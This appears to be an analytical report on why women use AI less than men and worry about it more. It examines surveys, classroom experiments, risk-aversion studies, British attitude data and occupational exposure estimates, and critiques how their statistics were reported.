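Employed women are less likely than employed men to report that they have AI training, a mentor or encouragement from their employer to use AI, according to the Shorenstein Center. Among both women and men, those who have this support use AI more and feel more confident with it. Unequal support could therefore explain the gender gap in use, but it may not be the cause, because employers are likely to train people whose jobs already involve AI.

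Offering women more courses might not be enough. In the California survey in which more men than women wanted compulsory AI education, 46% of women and 31% of men had little or no interest in AI training at work (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some of those women may think, perhaps correctly, that AI has little to offer in their current jobs. Others may have had no encouragement to think otherwise.

### A ban on AI in a Norwegian classroom

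Rules matter too, and here there is an experiment. Carvajal and colleagues asked the Norwegian students to imagine an eight-week course on environmental policy. At random, half read that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT and half that the professor forbade it. The table gives the share who said they were likely or very likely to use it throughout the course:

| Professor's rule | Men | Women | Gap |
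|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT forbidden | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 |

The gender gap when AI was allowed is small enough to be due to chance. The ban lowered women's intended use by 37 points and men's by 21. Students were randomly assigned which rule to read, so the rule must have caused the difference between the two rows, at least in what students said they would do.

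The students' answers may not match what they would really do. Some men may just have been more willing to admit that they would break a rule. The researchers doubt this because the ban had its strongest effect on women with top grades, and it is not obvious why those women in particular would give the socially acceptable answer. The survey was also anonymous. However, the students came from one selective school and were answering questions about a hypothetical course.

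Some real-world evidence comes from the school itself, which published clear guidelines on AI in December 2023. Among students surveyed before then, men were more likely than women to use AI "all the time", but there was no such gap among those surveyed in 2024. The later group was small and consisted of different students, so the guidelines may not have caused the change. Men were still more likely to pay for AI, with 23% of men and 11% of women having a paid subscription.

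Women were also more inclined to see AI use as cheating. Half of the women and 64% of the men disagreed that using ChatGPT to help solve assignments is cheating. *Are Women Missing Out on AI* treats bans as a threat to women's future earnings, which they may be. But the gap under the professor's ban arises because two-thirds of the men intended to ignore it, so a school could close the gap just as well by enforcing the ban.

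### Judgements of women who use AI

Women may have reason to be careful about using AI. *When AI Met Gender*, by Seo and Chung, summarises a study in which British evaluators saw identical CVs written with AI support. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's, and they read a man's use of AI as initiative. Lean In, which campaigns for women at work, describes a similar study of software engineers. Women who used AI to write code were twice as likely as men to be seen as less competent for it, although the code was the same.

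The Norwegian researchers found something different when they asked 1,143 managers to rate fictional job candidates. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office, but men gained no such premium. The results are compatible if employers like to see AI among a woman's skills but give her less credit for work that AI helped to produce. Women would then have reason to learn AI but avoid disclosing that they use it.

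At California State University, Fresno, 61% of female students and 50% of male students said they would be embarrassed if people found out that they used AI, according to a university survey cited in a student opinion piece, The Collegian's *The New Gender Gap* (2026). If embarrassment leads more women than men to deny using AI, surveys will exaggerate the gap in use. Men's readiness to claim more than they know could have the same effect. Either could be why the Shorenstein Center's survey showed a gap in whether people had ever used AI, while the browsing records showed no significant one. There is no direct proof of either explanation, and neither can explain the gap in browsing time.

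### Why concern did not fall as use evened out

In the United States, women and men are now about equally likely to have used a chatbot, but not to use one every day, and men still spend a larger share of their browsing time on AI. Pew's headline figure for use includes both people who have tried ChatGPT twice and people who work with it for hours.

Even so, the change in ever-use was large, and it is worth asking how much it should have reduced the concern gap. In Pew's June 2025 survey, people who seldom interacted with AI were 20 points more likely to be mainly concerned than people who did so several times a day. Suppose that use itself causes the whole of that difference, and that trying a chatbot does as much to reassure people as using AI all day. The fall in the ever-use gap from 11 points to 3 would then have narrowed the concern gap by:

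(0.11 − 0.03) × 20 = 1.6 points

The margin of error on a gender gap in a survey of this size is about 3 points, so Pew would probably have missed the change even on these generous assumptions. By the same method, the remaining 7-point gap in daily use would account for another 1.4 points of the concern gap, which was 10 points in 2025.

The true effect of use is probably smaller, because some people avoid AI because it worries them. In Britain, people who worry about AI's effect on society use it less, and this link is stronger among women. Concern among Americans has not fallen as use has spread. The share who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share mainly concerned about AI went from 51% to 52%. Concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30, who are some of the heaviest users.

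People who use AI do not always approve of it. Some use it because their employer expects them to, and 57% of women read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Trying a chatbot can show a person whether it writes a decent letter, but it reveals much less about what AI will do to jobs or society over 20 years, which is what Pew asks about.

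## Attitudes to risk: a lottery question in the United States and Canada

If lack of experience explains little of the concern gap, part of it may come from differences in how women and men respond to uncertainty. Nobody knows how many jobs AI will create or destroy, so two people who expect the same outcome on average may judge the technology differently if one dislikes risk more.

In *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues attribute women's greater scepticism to a stronger dislike of risk and greater exposure to AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from its opt-in panel for the study in November 2023. The study makes a good case that women's support for AI depends more than men's on the odds that it will create jobs, but a weaker case that risk aversion is the reason.

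### An 11% difference between two averages

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. The averages come from a statistical model that compares women and men of the same age group, education and country.

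difference: 4.87 − 4.38 = 0.49 points

ratio: 4.87 / 4.38 ≈ 1.11

Women's average was therefore 11% higher than men's. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) and Euronews (2026) both reported this as women being about 11% more likely than men to say that the risks outweigh the benefits. Two averages are not enough to calculate that likelihood, because it also depends on how widely the answers are spread. If the answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.75, for example, about 48% of women and 41% of men would score above the midpoint, making women 17% more likely to do so.

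Even the correct 11% depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the scale had run from 1 to 11, the same answers would have averaged 5.87 and 5.38, a difference of 9%. The absolute gap is more informative: women scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale. With a standard deviation of 2.75, the standardized difference (d) is about 0.18, which is small and close to the gap on the technoparanoia scale. On the original scale, both averages are slightly below 5, so neither women nor men agreed on the whole that the risks outweigh the benefits.

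Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap is about as large as the well-known gender gap in attitudes to trade, where women are more protectionist than men. According to the University of Oxford, several members of the team had earlier compared women's and men's attitudes to automation and AI with their attitudes to offshoring in ten advanced economies. If the gaps have the same cause, some of women's concern about AI may be concern about economic disruption in general.

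### What the lottery question measures

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers offered respondents a choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000, with nothing if they lost. The choice was presumably hypothetical, since real payouts would have cost about $3 million. The gamble has the same average payoff as the certain option:

(0.5 × $2,000) + (0.5 × $0) = $1,000

Someone who cared only about the average payout would be indifferent between the certain $1,000 and the gamble. Economists call a person risk averse if they prefer the certain $1,000 because it avoids the chance of ending up with nothing. More women than men chose the certain money at every level of education.

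This choice is rational. Economists usually explain it by saying that extra money matters less the more a person already has. If the first $1,000 would cover overdue rent and the second would pay for a holiday, a certain $1,000 is better than a coin toss for $2,000 or nothing. People with little money have more reason to take the certain option, and women earn less than men on average, so part of the gender difference may reflect finances rather than temperament.

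The question is also crude, because it sorts people into two groups without measuring how much they dislike risk. One person might give up the gamble for as little as $500, and another for no less than $990, yet both would take the $1,000 and count as equally risk-averse.

### A gap only among the risk-averse

According to The Brighter Side of News, women and men who took the gamble rated AI about equally risky, and a clear gender gap appeared only among people who chose the guaranteed money.

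This looks like strong support for risk aversion as the explanation, but it fits the simplest version of that explanation badly. If the gap existed just because more women than men are risk-averse, women and men who gave the same answer to the lottery question should have rated AI alike. Among the risk-averse, they did not. Suppose that the share choosing the certain money was 15 percentage points higher among women, and that people who chose it rated AI a full point riskier. The difference in risk aversion would then account for:

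0.15 × 1 = 0.15 points

That is less than a third of the 0.49-point gap. The rest would have to come from risk-averse women seeing more risk in AI than risk-averse men do.

One possible reason is that the question is crude. If women who chose the certain money disliked risk more than men who did, a finer measure would explain more of the gap. Another possible reason is that risk aversion only matters when a person also sees a serious danger, and women see more danger in AI for some other reason. The study cannot separate these possibilities with a single question.

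The absence of a gap among the gamblers is also uncertain, because there may not have been many of them. If they made up a quarter of the sample, with 300 women and 460 men, the margin of error on the gap between women and men would be about 0.4 points. A gap nearly as large as the one in the full sample could then go undetected.

### The dispute over women, men and risk

Many economists consider it settled that women are more risk-averse than men. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, trace much of this agreement to a few kinds of experiment. In the Investment Game, a player divides a sum of money between a safe account and a lottery that pays 2.5 times the stake half the time and nothing otherwise. Charness and Gneezy reviewed these games in 2012 and found that men usually invest more than women, typically by 10% to 15% of the sum.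 In a task by Eckel and Grossman, players choose one of five lotteries, ranging from a guaranteed $16 to an even chance of $48 or nothing, and women tend to pick the safer ones.

Filippin and Crosetto looked at a third task, by Holt and Laury, which economists cite more than any other. Participants make ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff will switch to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, and the later a person switches, the more risk-averse they are.

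More than 500 published papers cited this task, but only 20 reported results for women and men separately, and three of those found a clear difference. Filippin and Crosetto therefore asked researchers for their original data and obtained it for 54 published studies with about 7,000 participants. Fewer than 10% of the studies showed a gender difference. In the pooled data, women were more risk-averse by about a sixth of a standard deviation, less than a third of the difference in the other two tasks.

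They noticed that the tasks with large gender differences share two features, a certain option and fixed 50–50 odds. Their data could not show which of the two matters, but the YouGov question has both:

| Task | Certain option | Fixed 50–50 odds | Gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Game | Yes | Yes | Usually clear |
| Eckel and Grossman | Yes | Yes | Usually clear |
| Holt and Laury | Only in the last choice | No | Small |
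| YouGov question | Yes | Yes | Clear |

The YouGov question is therefore the kind most likely to show that women are more risk-averse than men, and another task might have shown a much smaller difference. The choice of task affects how much of the concern gap risk aversion can explain. Suppose each additional standard deviation of risk aversion goes with 0.2 standard deviations more concern about AI. If women are half a standard deviation more risk-averse, that difference would account for 0.10 of the 0.18 gap, or more than half. A difference of a sixth of a standard deviation would account for 0.03, or less than a fifth.

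The evidence outside laboratory lotteries is also mixed. In 1999, Byrnes and colleagues combined 150 psychological studies of risks such as smoking, driving and gambling. Men took more risks in most categories, but the differences were usually small and some studies found the opposite. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* concludes that recent research finds fewer differences than economists used to claim.

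Julie Nelson, the economist who found large overlaps between women and men, objects to how economists interpret even the consistent results. *Not-So-Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Risk* (Nelson, 2013) re-examines Charness and Gneezy's review and argues that their method suits traits that divide individuals into distinct types, whereas the data show at most modest differences between group averages. Another paper by Nelson (2013) argues that stereotyping and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, have made the claim of a gender difference look more robust than it is. Filippin and Crosetto found no sign of selective reporting in studies that used the Holt and Laury task, so bias probably does not fully explain the reported difference.

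Nelson's objection weakens Borwein and colleagues' argument less than it might seem to, because they need to explain a small difference between averages, and a modest difference in risk aversion could contribute to that.

### Exposure: education and jobs

Exposure, the second proposed cause, is hard to measure because nobody knows which workers AI will affect most in the long run. The researchers mainly used education as their measure, assuming that people with university degrees can adapt more easily. In additional analyses, they estimated exposure from people's jobs.

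Graduates of both sexes saw less risk in AI than people without degrees, but women saw more risk than men at each level of education, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. Education cannot explain the 0.49-point gap, because the model behind that figure already compares women and men with the same education. It may even hide part of the gap, because women are rapidly overtaking men in education after secondary school (Hedrih 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*), which should be making them the less exposed group on this measure.

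Jobs are a more promising explanation. Women were more exposed than men by the job-based measure, largely because of the occupations they hold. But Fortune reports that women saw more risk than men both in jobs that AI is likely to complement and in jobs it could automate. Differences in job exposure could still explain part of the gap.

Among risk-averse people, exposure affected men's ratings somewhat more than women's. The question asked about risks to respondents' communities as well as to themselves, so men may have thought more about their own prospects and women more about other people's. Another possible explanation is that education predicts women's job security less well than men's.

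### The experiment on job gains

Survey answers alone cannot show that uncertainty causes the gap, so the team also ran an experiment. They preregistered their predictions and planned analysis, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Each participant read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers randomly varied the stated chance that the company would gain jobs overall, from 100% down to 30%, and asked how strongly participants supported the company's plan.

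When a net gain in jobs was certain, women supported the plan about as much as men did. Support fell in both groups as the chance of a gain declined, but it fell further among women. At a 30% chance, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98, a gap of 0.35 points.

Because the researchers assigned the odds at random, the odds must have caused support to fall and the gap to widen. Women probably don't simply dislike AI more than men do, because that difference should also have appeared at 100%, unless nearly everyone chose the highest level of support there and left no room for a gap.

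Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment does not quite show that, because lowering the odds made the outcome worse on average as well as less certain. At 30%, the company will probably not gain jobs, so even a person with no dislike of risk would have good reason to support the plan less.

A simple measure of uncertainty for an event with probability p is its variance:

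p × (1 − p)

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is zero at 100%, peaks at 0.25 at 50%, is still 0.21 at 30%, and falls back to zero at 0%. As the chance of a job gain approaches zero, the gender gap should therefore shrink again if women dislike the uncertainty itself, but keep growing if they care more about jobs. An experiment that stops at 30% cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would follow the lottery question and keep the average number of jobs fixed, for example by comparing a company that will certainly add 10 jobs with one that has an even chance of adding 20 or none.

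Women may also expect worse outcomes from AI than men do, which could make them warier of it even if they were equally comfortable with risk. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, analysed another YouGov survey from November 2023, with 6,056 people in the same two countries. They grouped respondents by how they thought AI would affect companies, consumers and workers. Women were more likely than men to be in the largest group, the 37.5% who expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only companies. Men were more likely to be among the 33.5% who thought AI would make workers better at their jobs.

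But beliefs cannot easily explain why the gap closed at 100%. A woman who thinks AI replaces people like her might still object to a company that adds jobs overall, since the new jobs could go to others. Perhaps a guaranteed gain reassured such women, or perhaps they accepted the researchers' scenario and set their own expectations aside.

Some people have not formed a firm expectation. Asked in the PNAS Nexus study to describe AI's benefits in their own words, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say that they did not know, and another 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure or to say that there were none. Men more often mentioned productivity and advances in medicine and science. Economists usually distinguish between risk, where the odds are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. The lottery question and the experiment both gave exact odds, but nobody can do so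 for AI's real effects, and a person may tolerate one kind of uncertainty better than the other.

### Support for regulation

In the conference paper *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also report that women's support for government intervention increased as AI's benefits became less certain. Men's support hardly changed between scenarios, according to ScienceBlog.

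If the case for regulation rests on lost jobs, it becomes stronger as job gains become less likely, so men's steadier opinions are not obviously more sensible than women's. A man might reasonably keep the same view if he wants regulation for other reasons, such as privacy, or doubts that governments can protect jobs. Because women's opinions followed the employment outlook more closely, good news about jobs could presumably lower their support for intervention, just as bad news raised it.

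The researchers warn that policies that ignore women's concerns could provoke a political backlash against AI. Their experiment measured opinions about an imaginary company, not voting behavior. Still, it suggests that lowering the risk of job loss might change women's minds. An employer's binding promise not to cut staff would address that risk directly, while courses on using AI would do little about it.

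Women and men can support stricter AI rules at similar rates. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* reports that 63.5% of participants in Spain and 62.2% in Germany supported much stricter oversight of AI safety, with essentially no difference between women and men. About one in ten opposed it. In Borwein and colleagues' survey of beliefs about AI, respondents could choose up to three of ten policies, and optimists and pessimists both chose regulating AI and retraining workers most often. A gender gap in views of AI may therefore matter less for whether to regulate it than for which harms the rules should address.

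### Other harms and later years

The data are from November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The gender gap in concern was still present in Pew's 2026 figures, but its link with attitudes to risk may not have lasted. Many more Americans have tried a chatbot since 2023, and people who have seen what AI does at their workplace may rely less on their general attitude to risk when judging it. Hedrih also cautions that attitudes may shift as people gain experience.

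The sample is another reason for care, because YouGov samples can be selective. In the United States, 4,868 people started the team's other YouGov survey from that month, but only 3,025 reached the final sample. Of the rest, 1,410 gave up, and YouGov removed others for rushing, failing attention checks or writing incomprehensible answers. As with any opt-in panel, such selection would distort the gender gap only if it affected women and men differently.

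A larger problem is that the experiment covered only jobs. If a general dislike of risk explained the concern gap, women should be more worried than men about almost every uncertain harm from AI. In the Maryland poll, the gap was wide for job losses but almost absent for a decline in personal connections. Even on jobs the direction varies. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing workers. Research on older hazards such as nuclear power has also found large differences among men, which a fixed difference between the sexes could not produce. Risk aversion may make women warier of AI in general, but explaining why the gap varies between harms requires looking at the harms themselves and at who expects to suffer from them.

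## Worry about harm to society: the British government's attitudes survey

One possible reason the gender gap varies from harm to harm is that many women are thinking of other people. Stephany and Duszynski argue that some women hold back from AI because they think it damages society, not because they lack the skill to use it. Their evidence comes from the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker, a survey run for the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). About 9,200 people answered it online in 2023 and 2024.

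The survey shows that people's views of AI's effects on society correlate with how much they use it. It gives much weaker support for the claims that this correlation is stronger among women and that concern for others explains it.

### Women and men who named the same risk

Stephany and Duszynski report that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women use generative AI at least once a week in their personal lives, which they count as frequent use. These figures seem to describe 2024 alone, since use was much lower in 2023. The gap is 5.3 points among all respondents, 9.3 points among those who worry about AI's effect on the environment and 16.8 points among those who worry about its effect on mental health.

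The survey measures worry narrowly. In the 2023 wave, DSIT showed people a list of possible risks to society and asked them to choose up to three as the greatest (*Public attitudes to data and AI*). Someone terrified of AI and someone mildly uneasy about it could choose the same three risks, and a person who left out mental health might still worry about it a great deal.

The appendix shows how often women and men who chose each risk used AI in 2024. Its figures differ slightly from those in the main text.

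| Chosen as one of the greatest risks | Women who use AI weekly | Men who use AI weekly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| Personal data | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Environment | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 |
| Lack of accountability | 15.2% | 17.1% | 1.9 |
| **All respondents** | **14.7%** | **20.4%** | **5.7** |

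Among people who chose mental health, the gender gap in AI use is almost 14 points wider than the overall gap, and men account for 13 of those points. Men who chose it used AI far more than other men, while women who chose it used AI about as often as women in general. An earlier version of Stephany and Duszynski's paper attributed the wider gaps to large falls in women's use, which is wrong for mental health.

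Personal data fits the argument better. Women who chose it used AI about 3 points less than women in general, while men's use hardly differed. But among people who chose disinformation or a lack of accountability, which are also harms to society, the gender gap in use was narrower than average.

It is not clear why men who named mental health used AI so much. Perhaps using AI led to the worry, because heavy users have noticed how attached people can become to chatbots. Age may contribute a little, since younger people use AI more and were more likely to name mental health in 2023 (16% of adults under 35, compared with 10% of those 55 and over), but this difference is too small to account for 13 points.

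About 278 women and 212 men chose mental health, so the margin of error on the gap between them is roughly 8 points. The gap is therefore probably wider than average, but it is also the widest of more than 30 listed in the appendix, and the most extreme result in a long list tends to be partly due to chance. Estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. The gap is 45.7 points among people who named mental health and also rated their knowledge of AI highly, but 6.0 points among those who named both mental health and job losses. If the first group has about 75 members, as the survey's overall numbers suggest, the margin of error on its gap is around 20 points.

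### How well worry predicts use

To measure worry about society in general, Stephany and Duszynski combined four of the risks into an index:

risk index = number chosen from mental health, environment, personal data and job losses / 4

Someone who chose job losses and the environment scores 0.5. Someone who chose terrorism, disinformation and a loss of human control scores 0, even though that person is also worried about AI. Of the eleven risks in the appendix, the four in the index also have the widest gender gaps in AI use, so an index built from the others might have given a weaker result.

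The appendix implies that women and men both average about 0.20 on the index. The averages are similar partly because everyone had the same three choices, however worried they were. The index can therefore help explain the gap in use only if worry affects women's behaviour more than men's.

Stephany and Duszynski looked for such a difference with random forests. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of simple questions, such as whether they have a degree. The researchers built separate models for women and men in three age groups. Each model predicted frequent use from the risk index, education, occupation and digital literacy, meaning how well people thought they could explain AI.

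The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen frequent user higher than a randomly chosen person who is not one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. These models scored between 0.61 and 0.70, so they did better than guessing but made many mistakes.

Among people aged 18 to 35, the risk index was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it came first for both. Among older people, it came first for women and second for men. The difference in rank is therefore sizeable only among young adults.

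The index accounted for 9% to 20% of the total importance of the predictors. The predictors together explained only a modest part of the variation in AI use, so this does not mean that worry explains up to 20% of it. The index may also rank higher than it should, because the charts from the earlier version split education and literacy into several levels, each ranked separately, but keep the index whole. Importance also has no direction, so the index can rank highly whether worried people use AI less or more.

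### Matching people from 2023 and 2024

DSIT surveyed different people each year, so the data cannot show whether individuals who became more optimistic also began to use AI more. Stephany and Duszynski instead matched people from 2023 with people from 2024 who had the same gender, age, education and occupation. They then asked how often the 2024 person used AI more than the 2023 person, and whether this was more common when the 2024 person was also more literate or more optimistic about AI's effect on society. They repeated the matching 100 times. The table gives the results for adults aged 18 to 35:

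| The 2024 person was | Women: share with higher use | Men: share with higher use |
|---|---|---|
| Not more literate | 18% | 19% |
| More literate | 31% | 46% |
| Not more optimistic | 14% | 22% |
| More optimistic | 34% | 38% |

Higher literacy was associated with a rise of 27 points for men and 13 for women. Higher optimism was associated with a rise of 16 points for men and 20 for women. Stephany and Duszynski therefore suggest that training alone might widen the gender gap, while greater optimism would narrow it.

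Women's rise with optimism was statistically significant and men's was not, but this is weak evidence that optimism matters more for women. The relevant comparison is between the two rises:

20 − 16 = 4 points

Men's 16-point rise was not significant, so its margin of error must be at least about 16 points. The margin on the 4-point difference must be larger still, so the data are compatible with optimism mattering more for men. The 14-point difference for literacy is more suggestive, but it could also be due to chance, because women's 13-point rise was not significant either. Among respondents of all ages, the link between optimism and use was only slightly stronger for women.

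The analysis compares more optimistic people with less optimistic people who resemble them in a few respects but may differ in many others. None of them is known to have changed their mind. The earlier version called the method a "synthetic intervention" and claimed that optimism raises young women's use, whereas the current one warns against reading the results as cause and effect. According to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the department also changed its question about AI's impact between the two years. This change may have shifted some answers.

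Using AI may also make people more hopeful about it, though the effect seems limited. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that people with good personal experiences of AI still worry about its effects on society.

The group of people who use AI may have changed since 2024. That year, 23% of UK adults used a chatbot at least weekly, at work or elsewhere. DSIT (2026) found in a new survey that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months, and that three-quarters of those users, or about 44% of all adults, used it weekly. The surveys differ in method and in what they count as AI, but the growth is too large for those differences to explain all of it. The opinions that set early users apart may matter less once AI is part of ordinary work.

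### Concern for others or for oneself

Stephany and Duszynski base the idea of concern for others partly on older research in which women showed more social compassion than men on average. The British survey did not measure compassion. It asked about risks to society, but a woman could have chosen job losses because she feared for her own job, and answers about mental health and personal data are equally ambiguous.

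Environmental damage is probably the clearest case of a harm that falls mainly on others. If concern for others kept women away from AI, women who chose this risk should use AI less than average, but they used it more (18.7% against 14.7%). Age could hide an effect, because younger adults use AI more and, in a separate question, worried more about the environmental impact of processing data. The risk to personal data is the one people can best avoid by not using a chatbot, and women who chose it did use AI less. This pattern fits self-protection at least as well as compassion.

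The American evidence is similar. In Pew's February 2026 survey, the gender gap was 18 points both when people forecast AI's effect on society and when they forecast its effect on themselves. If women worried mainly on behalf of others, the gap should have been wider on the question about society.

An experiment within the 2023 survey gives the idea some support. DSIT showed people pairs of imaginary uses of AI and asked which they preferred, varying the purpose, benefits and risks. The possible theft of personal information put people off most, and women slightly more than men. The possibility of bias against certain groups also had a slightly stronger effect on women, who may have been thinking of other people or may have expected AI to be biased against women. The purpose of the AI influenced people's choices more than twice as much as the risks did.

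It also isn't obvious that people who worry about others should stop using AI, since one person's refusal saves almost no electricity and protects almost no one's job. Some people will refuse on principle anyway, as some vegetarians refuse meat, while others will use AI and support stricter rules for it. Concern for others may therefore be a better guide to women's opinions of AI than to their use of it.

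### Reasonable caution or anxiety

Psychologists have interpreted similar differences as a sign of anxiety. For *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, Claudia Russo and colleagues surveyed 335 adults who were easy to recruit (a convenience sample). Nearly all were Italian, and their average age was 30. The survey's 21-item anxiety scale included the statement "Learning how an AI technique/product works makes me anxious." On a scale from 1 to 7, women averaged 4.00 and men 3.52, a standardized difference (d) of about 0.4. Women also used AI less and viewed it less positively.

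Russo and colleagues define AI anxiety as a fear that inhibits people from interacting with AI. They suggest that women feel more of it because stereotypes, a shortage of role models and limited experience make technology seem inaccessible to them. Stephany and Duszynski see women's hesitation more as a reasonable judgement about AI itself, because problems such as bias, misinformation and high energy use are well documented.

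The disagreement matters for policy. Governments should help women become familiar with AI if anxiety is the main problem, but if women have judged the risks to be too high, governments and companies should reduce those risks, which training would not do. But Russo and colleagues write that reducing anxiety would not close the gap by itself, and Stephany and Duszynski still see a place for training.

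Anxiety accounts for only a small part of the difference in attitudes in the Italian data. Each additional point of anxiety went with a fall in positive attitudes of 0.13 points among women and 0.27 among men, on a scale from 1 to 5. Women were 0.48 points more anxious, so anxiety accounts for somewhere between:

0.48 × 0.13 ≈ 0.06 points and 0.48 × 0.27 ≈ 0.13 points

The total difference in attitudes was 0.43 points, so most of it remains. Among people with little anxiety, women still viewed AI less positively than men did. This difference could reflect a considered judgement, though Russo and colleagues attribute it to how girls and boys grow up.

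Among UK adults who said they could explain AI in detail, 34% of women and 42% of men were frequent users, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main reason women use AI less. The relative gap was smaller in this group, where women's rate was 82% of men's, than in the whole sample, where it was 72%. However, people rated their own knowledge, and men may have overrated theirs.

Anxiety about operating AI also poorly explains opinions on AI that other people operate. A patient needs no technical skill when a hospital uses AI to read a scan, for example. Yet in August 2025, 59% of men and 49% of women in Great Britain said they would trust AI with some tasks in at least one public service, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025).

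In DSIT's 2026 survey, the most common reason non-users gave for not using AI was that they preferred doing things without it (44%). A third (33%) were worried about privacy or security, and 32% felt they did not know enough about AI. People could give several reasons, and the figures cover women and men together.

A person can be both anxious and right about the danger, but the two explanations can be told apart by finding out what would change the person's mind. In DSIT's 2023 experiment, half of the respondents read about a safeguard alongside each risk, and most of the risks then had less influence on their choices. This suggests that safeguards make people less cautious, but the published results do not show whether women responded more than men. A better test would be to randomly offer some women a course on using AI and others an AI tool with strong, independently checked privacy protections,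 and then record how much each group used AI over the following months.

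## Jobs: women's work and its exposure to AI

Women may also worry more about AI because they have more to lose from it at work. This could be true even if women and men had the same temperament and values, since a receptionist of either sex has more reason to worry about chatbots than a roofer does. In most countries AI could affect women's jobs more than men's, but the difference appears too small to explain much of the gap in concern.

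### How an exposure score works

An exposure score estimates how much of the work in an occupation AI could do or speed up. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, rate each one and average the ratings. Many follow a method that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, use a lower threshold, a time saving of 25%. In simplified form, a task gets a rating of 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the chatbot would also need other software or the ability to read images, and 0 otherwise. Workers report how important each task is to their job, and the researchers use their answers as weights:

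score = sum of (importance × rating) / sum of importance

Suppose a secretary writes letters (importance 1, rating 1), updates records in the company's database (importance 1, rating 0.5) and greets visitors (importance 0.5, rating 0). The score is:

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.6

With a score of 0.6, the secretary could gain or lose. The employer might use the time saved to offer more interesting work, or might employ fewer secretaries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a large call centre where AI raised the number of problems staff resolved per hour by 15%. Resolving the same number of problems would then take about 13% fewer staff (1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.87), but employment might not fall if cheaper service led the company to offer more of it.

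How people use AI seems to matter for young workers' employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compares occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude for the work involved. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks. Employment in this age group showed no clear relationship with how often users work through a task with Claude.

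The ratings are uncertain. Henseke and colleagues had nine AI models rate the same tasks, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were much more consistent. The claim that secretaries are more exposed than carpenters is therefore safer than any estimate of the percentage of all jobs that are highly exposed.

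### Women's and men's exposure around the world

The best-known estimates by sex come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. In high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men work in the occupations with the most potential for automation, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (2026). Worldwide, the share for women is 4.7%, according to UN News (2025). The occupation ratings began with 1,640 workers in Poland, who judged how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed their answers, and a statistical model extended them to nearly 30,000 tasks.

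A newer ILO brief finds that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16% and 3%. These figures count occupations, not workers, so a rare job counts as much as one that employs millions. According to People Matters, the brief covers 82 female-dominated and 89 male-dominated occupations, so the shares in the highest exposure categories amount to about 13 and 3 occupations. Most of the 436 occupations are mixed.

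Murugan and colleagues combined the ILO's ratings with employment data and found that women were more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries. In the median country, the difference between the sexes was 13.7% of the national average score. Women hold more of the white-collar and sales jobs that AI can affect. In the Philippines, women's exposure score was 0.30 and men's was 0.22. Women in India were less exposed than men, at 0.20 compared with 0.22, because many of them work in agriculture and household businesses.

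Whether women's or men's jobs are more exposed also depends on the kind of AI. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, finds that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to language models, the technology behind chatbots, while male-dominated ones are more exposed to AI technologies in general. A poll respondent who worries about "AI" could mean either. Cerquitelli also finds that exposure in male-dominated occupations is highest in skilled, well-paid work, while in female-dominated ones it is about as high in low-paid work as in well-paid work.

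### Pew's analysis of employment

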